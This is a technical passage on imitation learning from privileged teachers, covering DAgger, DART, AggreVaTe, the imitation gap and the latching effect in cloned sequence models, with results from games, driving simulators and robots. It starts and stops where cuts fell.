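DAgger turns the problem of unfamiliar states into ordinary supervised learning, but it doesn't remove the error that comes from missing information. The builders can look for that error because the final training error on the pooled dataset is an estimate of $\epsilon_N$. If the training error stays high when they make the network bigger, the student is probably missing information that the teacher uses.

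### A kart, a plumber and some handwriting

The 2011 paper tested DAgger on two video games and a reading task. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, the teacher was a human player. The student set the steering five times a second, using a weighted sum of the pixel colours in a 25-by-19 image. The track floats in space, so Ross and colleagues counted how often the kart fell off per lap. They added one lap of labels, about 1,000 images, in each of 20 rounds. Cloning did not improve with more laps. The SMILe student still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. The DAgger student almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15.

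In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a near-optimal planner that read the game's full internal state and could simulate the exact result of each button press. The student received a coarse grid of Mario's surroundings over the last four frames, along with its own recent actions, and used four linear classifiers to decide which of four buttons to press. Students trained by cloning often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so no demonstration showed what to do once Mario was touching the obstacle. DAgger's early students got stuck in the same way, but the planner labelled those states, and later students learned to get free.

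The DAgger student travelled an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long when the teacher acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when $\beta$ was halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that this small difference arises because a stuck Mario fills the dataset with near-identical images, and an occasional action from the teacher frees him so that the rest of the run yields new ones. When $\beta$ was instead multiplied by $p=0.9$ each round, the student learned much more slowly and was still improving when training stopped. The teacher was still choosing about one action in seven in round 20, the last round.

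Both figures are well short of the full length of a stage. The student was limited to a linear policy and saw less than the planner, so the experiment doesn't show how much each limitation contributed to the shortfall.

In the reading task, the student read handwritten words one letter at a time and could use its guess for the previous letter. It got 82% of letters right when it ignored the previous letter, 83.6% when trained with the correct previous letter as input, and 85.5% when trained by DAgger with its own guesses as input. The gain is modest, and DAgger had less to correct here than in the games because only a small part of each input depends on what the student did before. For the same reason, the older method SEARN did well here when set to replace the whole policy each round, though that setting was unstable on Mario.

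### What the teacher has to be able to do

For behaviour cloning, the teacher only has to perform the task. DAgger needs a teacher that can give an action, without carrying it out, for any state the student reaches, including many that the teacher would never enter. It also needs many of these labels. The Mario experiment used 5,000 per round, or 100,000 over 20 rounds.

People can label the states a student reaches, as the kart player did, but the task doesn't suit them. A driver normally feels the kart respond and corrects the steering accordingly. Someone labelling a DAgger run turns a wheel that doesn't affect where the kart goes. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes the work as tedious for human supervisors. It also notes that a physical robot may have to enter dangerous states during training, and that retraining after every round uses a lot of computation.

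A teacher that is a program in a simulator avoids most of these problems, because computing a label takes one more function call and a crash does no damage. In his lecture *Learning by Cheating*, Bagnell presents the Mario planner as the original example of this kind of teacher. Outside a simulator, somebody has to measure the privileged information while the student drives. An off-road racing project did this by giving expensive sensors to the planner that taught its neural network.

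A planner can label unusual states as it would any others, because it computes each answer from scratch. A neural network teacher may give bad labels when the student reaches states far outside the teacher's own training data. DAgger can't detect these bad labels because it treats the teacher's action as correct by definition.

### A driving teacher built to answer anywhere

The 2019 driving paper *Learning by Cheating* made this combination of a privileged teacher and relabelling well known, and it explicitly addressed the problem of unusual states. A hand-written autopilot in the CARLA simulator first supplied 100 drives, about four hours in all. A first network learned to copy the autopilot from an overhead map showing lanes, traffic lights, cars and pedestrians. During training, a program shifted the map by up to a metre, rotated it by up to five degrees, and moved the correct route to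 match. The network learned from this to get back into its lane from positions the autopilot had never been in. This first network then became the teacher for a second network, which had a single forward-facing camera.

Both networks also received a navigation command (follow the lane, go left, go right or go straight). Since the teacher was a network, it could output an answer for all four commands at once, and the student could learn from all four in every image. The paper calls this "white-box" supervision. An experiment in a town and weather not seen in training separates the effect of white-box supervision from the effect of using the student's own states.

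| How the camera student learned | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Directly from the autopilot's drives | 20% |
| From the map-reading teacher, on the autopilot's drives | 16% |
| The same, with the student's own drives added | 64% |
| From answers to all four commands, on the autopilot's drives | 96% |
| From answers to all four commands, with the student's own drives added | 100% |

A better teacher made no difference by itself. Adding the student's own states quadrupled the success rate, as expected from the theory. The fourth row is more surprising, because the student never drove during training and still did better than with DAgger alone. One reason may be that the student learns to recover from a wrong position when an image taken halfway through a left turn is labelled with what to do if the command were suddenly "go right". The difference between 96% and 100% is only a run or two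 on a test of 25 routes, so this experiment gives little evidence of how much relabelling adds once the images already have labels for other commands. The recorded drives also contained no deliberate disturbances, which other driving systems of the time relied on, and the paper cites this as one reason for the low scores in the first two rows.

The results set a record in 2019 and are now mainly of historical interest, but they also show how the teacher limits the student. When a new version of the simulator made traffic harder, the student completed 51% of routes in dense traffic under familiar weather, compared with 46% for its map-reading teacher and 60% for the autopilot. The student had caught up with its teacher. The remaining gap to the autopilot arose earlier, when the teacher copied the autopilot imperfectly, so further relabelling by that teacher could not close it.

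### More labels, or labels in better places?

A student trained with DAgger usually ends up with more data than one trained by behavior cloning, so a simple comparison can't show whether the method or the extra data made the difference. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods using the same number of labels for each.

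A robot arm pushes objects on a crowded table until it can grasp a particular one. The teacher gets the position of every object. The student, called TRACE, loses sight of objects whenever the arm is in the way. It compensates with a memory of earlier observations and a forecast that the teacher computes once, before the arm moves. At each step, the student chooses one of 16 short pushing motions. All the students had the same network and the same number of training updates, and the test used 511 new simulated scenes.

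| States in the training data | Labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| The student's | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| The teacher's | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| Both, after three DAgger rounds | 111,555 | 90.7% |

With equal numbers of labels, labeling the student's states instead of the teacher's raised success by 21 percentage points. Even 26,373 labels on the student's states beat more than four times as many on the teacher's. This is the clearest evidence so far that DAgger's benefit comes mostly from which states are labeled, though it covers only one task, with known object shapes and one teacher.

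Extra demonstrations helped by 12 points here, though they had not helped in the kart game. This is probably because a recurrent neural network can become more accurate than a linear steering rule.

Most of DAgger's gain came in the first round, which raised the student's success rate from 66.7% to 87.1%. The next two rounds added 2.0 and 1.7 points, increases small enough to be chance. The teacher, with full information, succeeded in 96.7% of scenes. Some of the remaining six-point gap may exist because the student sees less than the teacher. Removing the student's memory lowered its success rate by another five points.

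On a real arm, TRACE succeeded in 90% of 40 trials and the teacher in 95%. The arm had to move out of the camera's view almost 17 times per trial to give the teacher the full information it needs, and a trial took 193 seconds instead of 67. This delay helps explain why labelling normally happens in simulation.

The technique also works with far more complicated bodies. Xue, Ben and colleagues (2025), in *VIRAL*, trained a humanoid robot to walk between two tables, put one object down, pick up another and turn around. The teacher received the true positions of all objects, while the student had a colour camera and its joint sensors. Training used about 65,000 simulated robots at once on 64 graphics processors. The teacher controlled half of these robots and the student controlled the other half, and the teacher labelled both. Some runs therefore contain only the teacher's behaviour and others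 only the student's, whereas DAgger's $\beta$ has the two take turns within a run.

When the teacher controlled every robot, which is plain cloning, the training error fell quickly but the student was brittle. It couldn't correct its own mistakes, and it did badly both in a second simulator and on the real robot. The half-and-half student learned slightly more slowly but worked much better, succeeding in 54 of 59 consecutive real trials (92%). A person with over 1,000 hours of remote-control practice succeeded every time, and a person with about an hour's practice succeeded 73% of the time. Anyone choosing between the students by training error would have chosen the clone, because that error was averaged over the teacher's states.

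### Reaching similar states without running the student

A builder who can't let a half-trained student drive can instead add random noise to the teacher's commands while it demonstrates, as Laskey and colleagues do. For example, the delivery robot's planner commands the robot to go straight, the noise turns the wheels a few degrees left, and the planner then has to steer back. The camera records the recovery, and each image goes into the dataset with the planner's command before noise was added.

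The noise should push the robot about as far off course as the finished student's errors will. That student doesn't exist yet, so DART alternates between the two. It gathers some noisy demonstrations, trains a student on them, and measures how the student's actions $\hat\pi(s_t)$ differ from the teacher's $\mu(s_t)$. The next round of noise has the covariance

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\mu(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\mu(s_t)\big)^{\top}\right]$$

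scaled up or down to match a guess at the final student's total error. If the student tends to get the steering wrong and the speed right, then most of the noise goes into the steering.

On simulated walking robots, DART did about as well as DAgger, and with a simulated humanoid it needed as little as a third of the computing time. DART's noise lowered the teacher's reward during training by only 5%, whereas the students that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the teacher. On a physical robot, running such students could cause many more falls. When four people taught a real robot to push clutter aside and grasp an object, adding noise improved the result by an average of 62% over plain cloning.

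The 2019 driving paper contains a similar result. One baseline predicted the overhead map from the camera image and drove by the predicted map. It completed 30% of routes in an unfamiliar town under familiar weather, and 65% after training on drives with disturbances in a fifth of the frames.

Laskey and colleagues prove that noise brings the teacher's states closer to those of an imperfect student. They note that it doesn't help if the student can copy the teacher perfectly from the available data, and that their proof assumes the noise doesn't change how the teacher behaves, which may not be true of a human teacher. Random pushes to the left and right also tend to cancel out, so a student that always steers slightly left drifts further than noise of the same size would carry the teacher. After a wrong guess, the student ends up in a blocked corridor that the planner has no reason to enter,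 and noise around the planner's path will rarely take the planner there.

The teacher can also label invented states. Galashov, Merel and Heess (2022), in *Data augmentation for efficient learning from parametric experts*, take each recorded state, change readings such as the joint angles by small random amounts, and ask the teacher what it would do there. They do this without moving the robot, even in simulation. On two tasks with a simulated humanoid and one in which an arm inserts a peg, this needed far fewer demonstrations than cloning. A variant that used the same altered states but kept the original action did no better than cloning, because it teaches the robot to repeat the same action after a small deviation when it needs to learn a different one.

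They also tried the peg task with a privileged teacher that knew where the hole was, while the student had to find it with a camera. With enough demonstrations, their method did about as well as when the student was told the position, while cloning failed. The image presumably showed the hole clearly enough, so the student had the same information in a harder form. Adding invented states to DAgger also reduced how much driving DAgger needed, so the two techniques can work together. But the method needs a teacher that can label states nobody has visited, some of which may be physically impossible.

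### Letting the teacher finish the run

DAgger counts how often a student disagrees with the planner but ignores the consequences. If two students each disagree on 1% of steps, it rates them the same, even if one's errors bump the robot into walls and the other's send it down the stairs. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives a worse example, in which a student learns to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert just keeps the wheel straight, which is very easy to copy, so a student that drives off at once can agree with the expert almost all the time.

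Their method, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), measures the cost instead. In each run the student drives up to a randomly chosen step $t$. The robot then tries some action $a$, perhaps a random one, and the teacher takes over and finishes the run. The computer stores the state, the step, the action and the total cost from there on, written $Q(s_t, a)$. The next student learns from all the data so far to choose actions with a low $Q$. Everything else follows DAgger, and the guarantee becomes

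$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\mu) + T\,(\epsilon_{\text{class}} + \epsilon_{\text{regret}})$$

plus a term that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. Here $\epsilon_{\text{regret}}$ plays the part of $\gamma_N$, and $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the average extra cost per decision of the best available student, if the teacher finishes each run. Recoverability has disappeared from the formula, because the method measures what each mistake costs and no longer has to charge the maximum for all of them.

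*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) treats DAgger as the special case in which the only cost is the distance from the teacher's action. It also compares the student's choices with the teacher's, and on that measure $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ can be negative. A student trained this way can therefore outperform its teacher, which is hard to achieve by counting disagreements.

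AggreVaTe gets less data from each run than DAgger does. A 100-step run gives DAgger 100 labelled states, but it gives AggreVaTe the cost of only one action in one state. A planner that already computes the cost of every action can supply many more of these costs, but a person can't, and Bagnell lists this among the reasons for using a program as the teacher. Boyalakuntla and colleagues use an approximation that needs less data. They keep DAgger's labels but give up to three times as much weight to decisions made when the arm has little time or movement left to recover.

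The cost $Q$ also has a flaw that matters a great deal for privileged teachers, which is that it is calculated as if the teacher will do the rest of the driving, when the student will. Ross and Bagnell describe two roads to the same goal, a short one along a narrow ridge and a long, safe one. The expert crosses the ridge without trouble, so the measured cost is always lower for the short road. Even if no available student can drive on the ridge, training will still send the student there, and it will eventually fall off, although a student that took the long road would have arrived. The same problem arises with a planner that has a map, at every turn where the map matters, because the planner's costs don't include the trouble the student will have continuing without one.

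## What copying produces when the student cannot see what the teacher sees

The planner's recommended actions, like its costs, don't account for the limits on what the student can see. Suppose this is the only difficulty, and the student has unlimited training data and a network large enough to represent any rule for turning observations into actions. Training then produces a definite policy, which can be far worse than the best one available to the student.

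### The best copy is an average

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved that the best copy averages the teacher's actions over all the states that look the same to the student. Let $d$ be the distribution of states in the training data, whoever was driving, and let $f(s)$ again be the observation that state $s$ produces. With the logarithmic loss, training looks for

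$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\Big[-\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,\log \pi(a\mid f(s))\Big]$$

Now sort the states by observation. The student has to use the same action probabilities in every state that produces $o$, so the loss becomes

$$\sum_o d(o)\Big[-\sum_a \bar\mu(a\mid o)\,\log \pi(a\mid o)\Big], \qquad \bar\mu(a\mid o)=\sum_{s:\,f(s)=o} d(s\mid o)\,\mu(a\mid s)$$

$d(s\mid o)$ is the probability that the true state is $s$ when the student sees $o$, so $\bar\mu$ is the teacher's behaviour averaged over the states that could have produced $o$. For any fixed probabilities $p$, the sum $-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a)$ is smallest when $q=p$. This is Gibbs' inequality, which holds because $\log x \le x-1$, so $\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$ can't exceed $\sum_a (q(a)-p(a))$, which is at most zero. The best copy is therefore $\pi=\bar\mu$.

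At the T-junction, $\bar\mu$ is half "left" and half "right", and the average loss there can't fall below $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the teacher and $\bar\mu$ the imitation gap.

Copying the teacher's average behavior can do worse than always making the same choice. If the boxes block the left corridor on 90% of days, the copy goes right 90% of the time regardless of where the boxes are, so it picks the blocked corridor on 18% of days. Always going right would fail on only 10%. Builders can fix this fault by making the robot take its most probable action, but that doesn't help when the odds are even or when the teacher never takes the action the student needs.

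### A door that the teacher never opens

Weihs and colleagues illustrate the second case with Poisoned Doors, a game with $m$ doors. The first door needs a code, which is the same in every game, and gives a reward of 1. One of the other doors gives 2 and the rest give $-2$, and the good door changes at random from game to game. The teacher sees which door is good and opens it. The student can't see this, so its best policy is to learn the code and get 1 every time.

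The student's view before choosing is always the same, so the copy opens each of the $m-1$ doors without a code equally often. Its expected reward is

$$\frac{2-2(m-2)}{m-1} = -\frac{2(m-3)}{m-1}$$

With four doors this is $-2/3$. With ten it is about $-1.56$, with a hundred about $-1.96$, and it approaches $-2$ as the number of doors grows. Picking the most probable door wouldn't help, because every door without a code has the same expected reward. The copy never tries the first door, because it averages the teacher's actions and the teacher never opens that door.

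In experiments with four doors and a ten-symbol code, cloned students scored $-0.62$, slightly above the prediction, probably because the figure is for the best of ten training runs with different settings. A student that learned only from rewards did better, scoring 0. It never found the code, one of 59,049 possibilities, but it learned to stay away from the other doors.

### Wandering between two ends

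In a second example, the one-dimensional Lighthouse, the student stands in the middle of a line, $L$ steps from either end. The goal is equally likely to be at either end. The student sees $v$ steps in each direction and remembers what it has seen. The teacher is given the goal's location and walks straight there in $L$ steps.

A sensible student picks a side and walks until that end comes into view. If the goal isn't there, it turns round. Reaching the goal takes $L$ steps if the guess was right and $3L-2v$ if it was wrong, or $2L-v$ on average.

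Weihs and colleagues average the teacher's actions over all possible paths, weighted equally. Until an end comes into view, half of the states behind each observation have the goal on the left and half on the right, so the copy moves left or right with equal probability at every step. This random walk takes $(L-v)^2$ steps on average to get within sight of an end. The copy then goes straight to the goal, which takes another $L$ steps on average. With $L=10$ and $v=1$, the teacher needs 10 steps, the sensible student 19 and the copy 91. With $L=100$ and the same $v$, the sensible student needs 199 steps and the copy 9,901.

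The training loss does not reflect this difference. In the middle of the line, a student that always walks right and a student that chooses each step by coin toss both match half of the teacher's labels. The logarithmic loss is lower for the coin-tossing student, because it heavily penalises confident wrong predictions.

Weihs and colleagues also built a two-dimensional version with the goal in one corner of a square, and varied how far the teacher could see. Students that could see as far as their teacher performed close to the best possible level. They did much worse when the teacher saw even slightly farther, although the largest gaps were not always the most harmful.

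### Averaging left and right

With continuous actions the average can be an action that the teacher would never take. Suppose a box stands in the middle of the corridor, and the planner passes it by steering 15 degrees left or 15 degrees right, depending on what lies farther on, out of the camera's view. Each happens half the time. If the student outputs a single angle $a$ and training minimises the squared error, then the expected error is

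$$\tfrac12(a+15)^2+\tfrac12(a-15)^2 = a^2+225$$

The expected squared error is smallest at $a=0$, so the student drives straight into the box. In general, a student trained to minimize squared error learns the mean of the teacher's actions for each observation the student sees. The remaining loss is the variance of those actions, which is 225 here.

A diffusion policy, or a student that outputs probabilities for many angles, can treat left and right as separate options. It gets past the box but still picks the wrong side half the time.

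### Why the teacher doesn't search or take care

Some actions are useful only because they provide information, like looking down both corridors before choosing one. A teacher that acts optimally on full information gains nothing from these actions, so they won't appear in any average of its actions.

Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, measured how much reward this loses in two small grid games. Each step subtracts 2 from the reward, reaching the goal adds 20, and hitting the hazard subtracts 100. In Frozen Lake, the hazard is a patch of weak ice that only the teacher can see, so the teacher crosses the lake and avoids the patch. A student that can't see the patch should walk around the lake, but one trained to copy the teacher crosses it. In Tiger Door, a button reveals which of two places is safe, but the copying student goes straight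 to one of them without pressing the button.

| Task | Teacher | Best student policy | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Doors, four doors (reward) | 2 | 1 | −0.67 |
| Frozen Lake (reward) | 10.66 | 4 | −26.6 |
| Tiger Door (reward) | 6 | 2 | −54 |
| Lighthouse, $L=10$, $v=1$ (steps, fewer is better) | 10 | 19 | 91 |

The difference between the first two columns of numbers comes from the missing information, and no training method can avoid it. The difference between the last two comes from copying, and it is larger in every row. In Tiger Door, the scores are consistent with a seven-step walk that ends with a total reward of 6 or $-114$. Pressing the button would add only two steps, lower the total by 4, and remove the risk.

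All four are toy problems designed to show the effect. Weihs and colleagues found the same thing on larger grids, where the student has to find a way past lava or walls in the dark and can switch on the light. Their teacher computes the shortest path from the full map, so it doesn't need the light and never switches it on. When the light was always on, the best pure imitation method scored 0.88 with lava and 0.96 with walls, out of a maximum of 1. When the student had to switch it on, the scores were 0 and 0.11, even though the lava grid was smaller. ADVISOR, their method for following the teacher only where the student can, reached 0.80 and 0.45.

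A student can also search badly when searching requires no special action. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a student that can keep trying three doors until it finds the right one. If it copies a teacher that always goes to the right door, it picks at random on every attempt and may return to a door that has just failed. It needs three attempts on average, while a student that rules doors out needs two. Poddar and colleagues show that a student with memory can still learn to rule doors out, but their method can't teach an action like pressing the button if the teacher never does anything that would reveal the missing fact.

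### How a wrong guess leads to unfamiliar states

More demonstrations could lower the probability of a first mistake in the proof that gave $T^2\epsilon$, but at the junction that probability stays at 1/2 however many there are. On a route with three such junctions, a cloned student therefore takes the planner's path on only one run in eight.

On the other runs, the student reaches states that no demonstration covers, such as the pile of boxes or the wrong end of the Lighthouse line. Its behaviour there depends on how its network happens to generalise, so a wrong guess may do much more harm than wasting the few steps needed to turn round.

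Poddar and colleagues observed this on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cube with its cameras switched off. The teacher, trained in simulation, was given the cube's position and grasped it directly, so its demonstrations didn't include searching for the cube after a miss. The cloned student, which was given only the positions of its joints and gripper, sometimes missed. It should then have tried another spot, but its behaviour broke down.

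### What relabelling changes

Relabelling can teach the student to back out once it is facing the boxes. The right action is much the same in every state that could produce those images, so the student no longer needs the fact it cannot see.

At the junction itself, relabelling changes nothing. Warrington and colleagues prove the averaging result for data gathered by any policy $\eta$, and the best copy is then

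$$\bar\mu_\eta(a\mid o)=\sum_{s:\,f(s)=o} d_\eta(s\mid o)\,\mu(a\mid s)$$

Which policy acts in the environment affects only the weights $d_\eta(s\mid o)$. When the student acts, the weights and its behaviour depend on each other, and repeated training settles where the two agree. The result is still an average of the same teacher's actions. In Poisoned Doors, even the weights stay the same, because the student chooses before it has done anything. DAgger scored $-0.59$ there, and cloning scored $-0.62$.

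Changing the weights can also make the student worse. Suppose the Lighthouse student is cloned from the teacher's own runs and remembers its own past moves. In those runs, a first step to the right occurs only when the goal is on the right, so the student learns to keep going the way it started. It picks a side at random, walks straight there and finds the goal half the time. If it reaches the wrong end, it hasn't been trained on what to do there. With DAgger, the student's first step is random and unrelated to the goal's position, so the teacher labels the next state "left" in half of the runs and "right" in the other half. As the student's own runs come to make up most of the data, it learns to turn round at the wrong end, but it also learns to choose a direction at random at every step.

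Poddar and colleagues make this argument about doors that take several steps to reach, and conclude that DAgger generally explores worse than cloning in such tasks. DAgger also did worse than cloning on the lit grids of Weihs and colleagues, scoring 0.14 against 0.88 with lava and 0.31 against 0.96 with walls. Contradictory labels may be the reason, because the student saw only a small area in front of it while the teacher used the whole map, but a limit of one million training steps could also have lowered DAgger's scores. Relabelling greatly helped the robot arm that Boyalakuntla and colleagues trained to retrieve objects from clutter, even though its teacher was also privileged. That student had a memory and a forecast that made up for most of what it couldn't see.

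DAgger's guarantee contains all of this in the error rate $\epsilon_N$. If the teacher always picks the same action in the same state, then a student that sees $o$ disagrees with it with probability at least

$$1-\max_a \bar\mu(a\mid o)$$

The average of this over the pooled data is a lower bound on $\epsilon_N$, and a bigger network or more rounds can't reduce it for the same mixture of states. In Poisoned Doors, the bound is 2/3 for the choice of door. In the Lighthouse with $L=10$ and $v=1$, the coin-tossing student takes 81 steps on average before it sees an end, and half of them are wrong. Each wrong step adds two steps to the total, one out and one back, so $u=2$ and the 40.5 wrong steps account for the whole difference between the student's 91 steps and the teacher's 10.

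Warrington and colleagues show that copying an optimal teacher produces an optimal student if the disagreement between the two falls to exactly zero. If any disagreement remains, the student's reward may be arbitrarily low. For example, a student could match the teacher on nearly every step across the lake and still walk onto the weak ice.

An early robotics experiment may show such a floor. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), a student that used DAgger to copy an expert with full information learned quickly at first, then levelled off below the performance of a student trained on rewards. The paper suggests that the expert may have relied on facts missing from the student's images.

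### Estimating how much a student could copy

In a real task nobody knows $\bar\mu$ exactly, but we can estimate the floor from data. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (Meng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does this for programs that choose which medical tests to order before making a diagnosis. The teacher sees the patient's true diagnosis and the results of tests that nobody has ordered yet. It picks the test that would leave a fixed diagnosis program with the smallest error. The student sees only the results so far. It trains on random subsets of results, so most of the states it meets later are familiar, and missing information is the main remaining difficulty.

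If $a^*$ is the teacher's choice, no student can agree with it more often than

$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a P(a^*=a\mid o)\Big]$$

which is one minus the floor. Meng and colleagues call this ceiling recoverability, but it has nothing to do with $u$. To estimate it, they take each patient, find the patients with the most similar known results, and record how many of these share the teacher's most common choice. The average of these shares is the estimate. It ranges from 0.30 to 0.53 across six datasets, some of which have nothing to do with medicine and treat each column of a table as a test. When the student has only the information that comes free, the estimates are as follows.

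| Dataset | Tests to choose from | Estimated ceiling | Agreement by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube (artificial data) | 11 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Adult (census records) | 12 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Heart disease | 11 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 11 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| PhysioNet (intensive care) | 9 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Glioma (brain tumours) | 6 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

Even a perfect student would therefore disagree with about half or more of this teacher's first choices. The exact numbers are less certain. In a group of ten patients with eleven equally likely choices, the most common choice has a share of about 0.26 by chance, so with groups of that size the estimate for Cube would be barely distinguishable from no agreement. On the other hand, grouping patients who are similar but not identical can hide differences that a student could use. Meng and colleagues checked whether similar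 patients' diagnoses matched the diagnosis program's predictions. With only the free information, the correlation was above 0.9 for MiniBooNE but 0.54 for PhysioNet and 0.10 for Cube.

The paper attributes most of the difference between student and teacher to missing information. Changing the student's network moved accuracy by at most about one percentage point on average. A student trained on the test patients' own labels, which could memorise individual cases, closed only 16% to 54% of the gap in diagnostic accuracy. A shortage of data or an unsuitable network is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but these results don't measure how much a better student policy could gain. The teacher knows the diagnosis and can pick whichever test happens to push the program towards it, so its accuracy (95% on brain tumours, against the student's 82%) is not a realistic target.

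A student can also perform well despite a low ceiling. On the brain tumour data, the student achieved 90% of the accuracy gain available from all the tests, at less than a quarter of their total cost. Another student, trained on random advice, was only about four percentage points less accurate, so choosing the wrong test must often make very little difference to accuracy. By contrast, a wrong door in Poisoned Doors carries a penalty of 4.

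## When the student's history can stand in for the missing information

Suppose the boxes that block one of the delivery robot's two corridors stay there until evening, and the robot passes the junction many times a day. On the first trip it can only guess which corridor is clear. On later trips it could do better, because its history (everything it has observed and done since the morning) contains clues about which corridor is blocked, even though no single image at the junction shows this. Whether a student learns to use these clues depends largely on whose histories it trains on.

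### Belief states

A belief state is the probability of each possible true state, given the student's whole history. Write it $b_t(s)$. After the action $a_t$ and a new observation $o_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule gives the next one:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \;\propto\; P(o_{t+1}\mid s')\,\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s)$$

The sum gives the probability of each state the action may have led to. The factor in front of it raises the probability of states in which the new observation is likely.

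Suppose the robot's only clue is a sensor that reports "clear" or "blocked" when the robot enters a corridor, and the report is wrong 20% of the time. Before the first trip, each corridor is equally likely to be the open one. If the robot goes left and the sensor reports "blocked", the probability that the right corridor is open rises to 80%. A second "blocked" report on the left raises it to 94%.

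The best copy of the teacher still averages the teacher's actions, but it now averages over the belief state:

$$\bar\mu(a\mid h_t)=\sum_s b_t(s)\,\mu(a\mid s)$$

where $h_t$ is the history. As the belief state concentrates on one state, the average turns into the teacher's action in that state. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, point out that this is the same as Thompson sampling, a well-known rule for making decisions under uncertainty. The robot draws a state at random from its belief state and does what the teacher would do there. It therefore tries both corridors early in the day and settles on the open one.

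A network that receives the history and learns to predict the teacher's actions can learn to approximate these formulas, so nobody has to program them. This is presumably how the four-legged robot of Lee and colleagues managed without direct measurements of the ground, since friction can be inferred from how a foot slips. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes a variant called RMA, in which the student learns to regenerate the privileged information from its own history.

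### How past actions mislead a clone

Now the student is cloned from the planner's trips, with the history as input. If the planner takes the open corridor on 95% of trips, its choice is better evidence about the boxes than the sensor reading, and the student's history contains both.

In the planner's runs, the history "went left, sensor reported blocked" comes mostly from days when the left corridor is open and the sensor is wrong. On days when the left corridor is open, this history has probability $0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.19$. On days when it is blocked, the planner has to slip and the sensor has to be right, so the probability is only $0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.04$. The left corridor is therefore open in 83% of these cases, and the planner usually goes left again. The clone learns to do the same. But when the clone drives, it chose left by a coin toss, so the sensor reading is its only evidence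 of whether the left corridor is open.

| Who made the trip "went left, sensor reported blocked" | Left corridor is open | Planner would go left next |
|---|---|---|
| The planner | 83% | 79% |
| The student, after a random first choice | 20% | 23% |

The error grows with each further trip. After three trips to the left and three reports of "blocked", the planner's data imply a 99% chance that the left corridor is open, but the correct figure is 1.5% if the student made those trips itself.

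Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, analyse this behaviour, which they call the latching effect. Let $c$ be a hidden fact that stays fixed during a run, such as which corridor is open. In the corridor example, their two formulas for the probability of $c$ become

$$p_{\text{clone}}(c\mid h)\propto p(c)\prod_i \mu(a_i\mid c)\,P(o_i\mid c,a_i), \qquad p_{\text{own}}(c\mid h)\propto p(c)\prod_i P(o_i\mid c,a_i)$$

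where $o_i$ is the sensor's report after the choice $a_i$. They differ only in the factor $\mu(a_i\mid c)$, the evidence in the teacher's choices. That factor is correct for histories the teacher produced. A student chooses without knowing $c$, so its probability of choosing $a_i$ is the same for every value of $c$ and cancels out. Ortega and colleagues express this in the language of causal inference. The student's actions are interventions, and it can learn about the hidden fact from their effects but not from the actions themselves.

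The smallest example has no noise. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and the teacher, who knows which is which, always opens the one with the prize. A model of the teacher's behaviour first picks a box at random. It then predicts the prize with certainty, because every box opened in the data contained one, even though the true chance is still 1/2.

With noise, a clone may or may not recover from a wrong start. If a clone in the corridor game has become nearly sure of the wrong corridor, its own choices count as evidence for that corridor, while the sensor's reports on average favor the right one. A source that is wrong at rate $x$ supplies an average of $(1-2x)\log\frac{1-x}{x}$ units of evidence per trip, which is 2.65 for the choices ($x=0.05$) and 0.83 for the sensor ($x=0.2$). The error therefore tends to grow, and the clone can go on taking the blocked corridor forever.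 If the planner made mistakes on 30% of trips, the sensor's evidence would be stronger and the clone would eventually recover. In this two-corridor game, the boundary between these outcomes lies exactly where the planner and the sensor are equally reliable, so copying a less reliable planner can produce a better clone.

Swamy and colleagues found similarly sharp boundaries in simulations with five options and 2,000 choices per run, where a slight change in the teacher's or the feedback's error rate could decide whether the clone ever matched the teacher. At error rates where the clone failed, it picked one option at random and repeated it, so it was right in a fifth of runs. A student that did not treat its own choices as evidence matched the teacher wherever the feedback carried any information.

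Ortega and colleagues print a few runs of a five-option game of this kind, each 20 choices long. The best option pays off 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the teacher picks the best option 60% of the time. In one run, the clone chose option 3 on 19 of 20 turns and never tried the best option. In another it settled on option 2, and in the third it found the best option. The student that treated its actions as interventions ended up choosing mostly the best option in all three of its runs. Three runs of each student are only an illustration, but they show the mechanism clearly.

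Latching also occurs outside toy problems. Swamy and colleagues list driving studies from 2006 to 2019 that reported cloned networks repeating their previous steering, braking or acceleration.

The clone's difficulty is a distribution shift in how often each true state lies behind the same history. This differs from the familiar shift in the example of the robot stuck by the wall, because the clone has seen plenty of examples of this history. "Went left, sensor reported blocked" makes up more than a tenth of the planner's first trips. With a larger network or more demonstrations, the clone would only reproduce the misleading 79% more exactly.

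### Labels on the student's own histories

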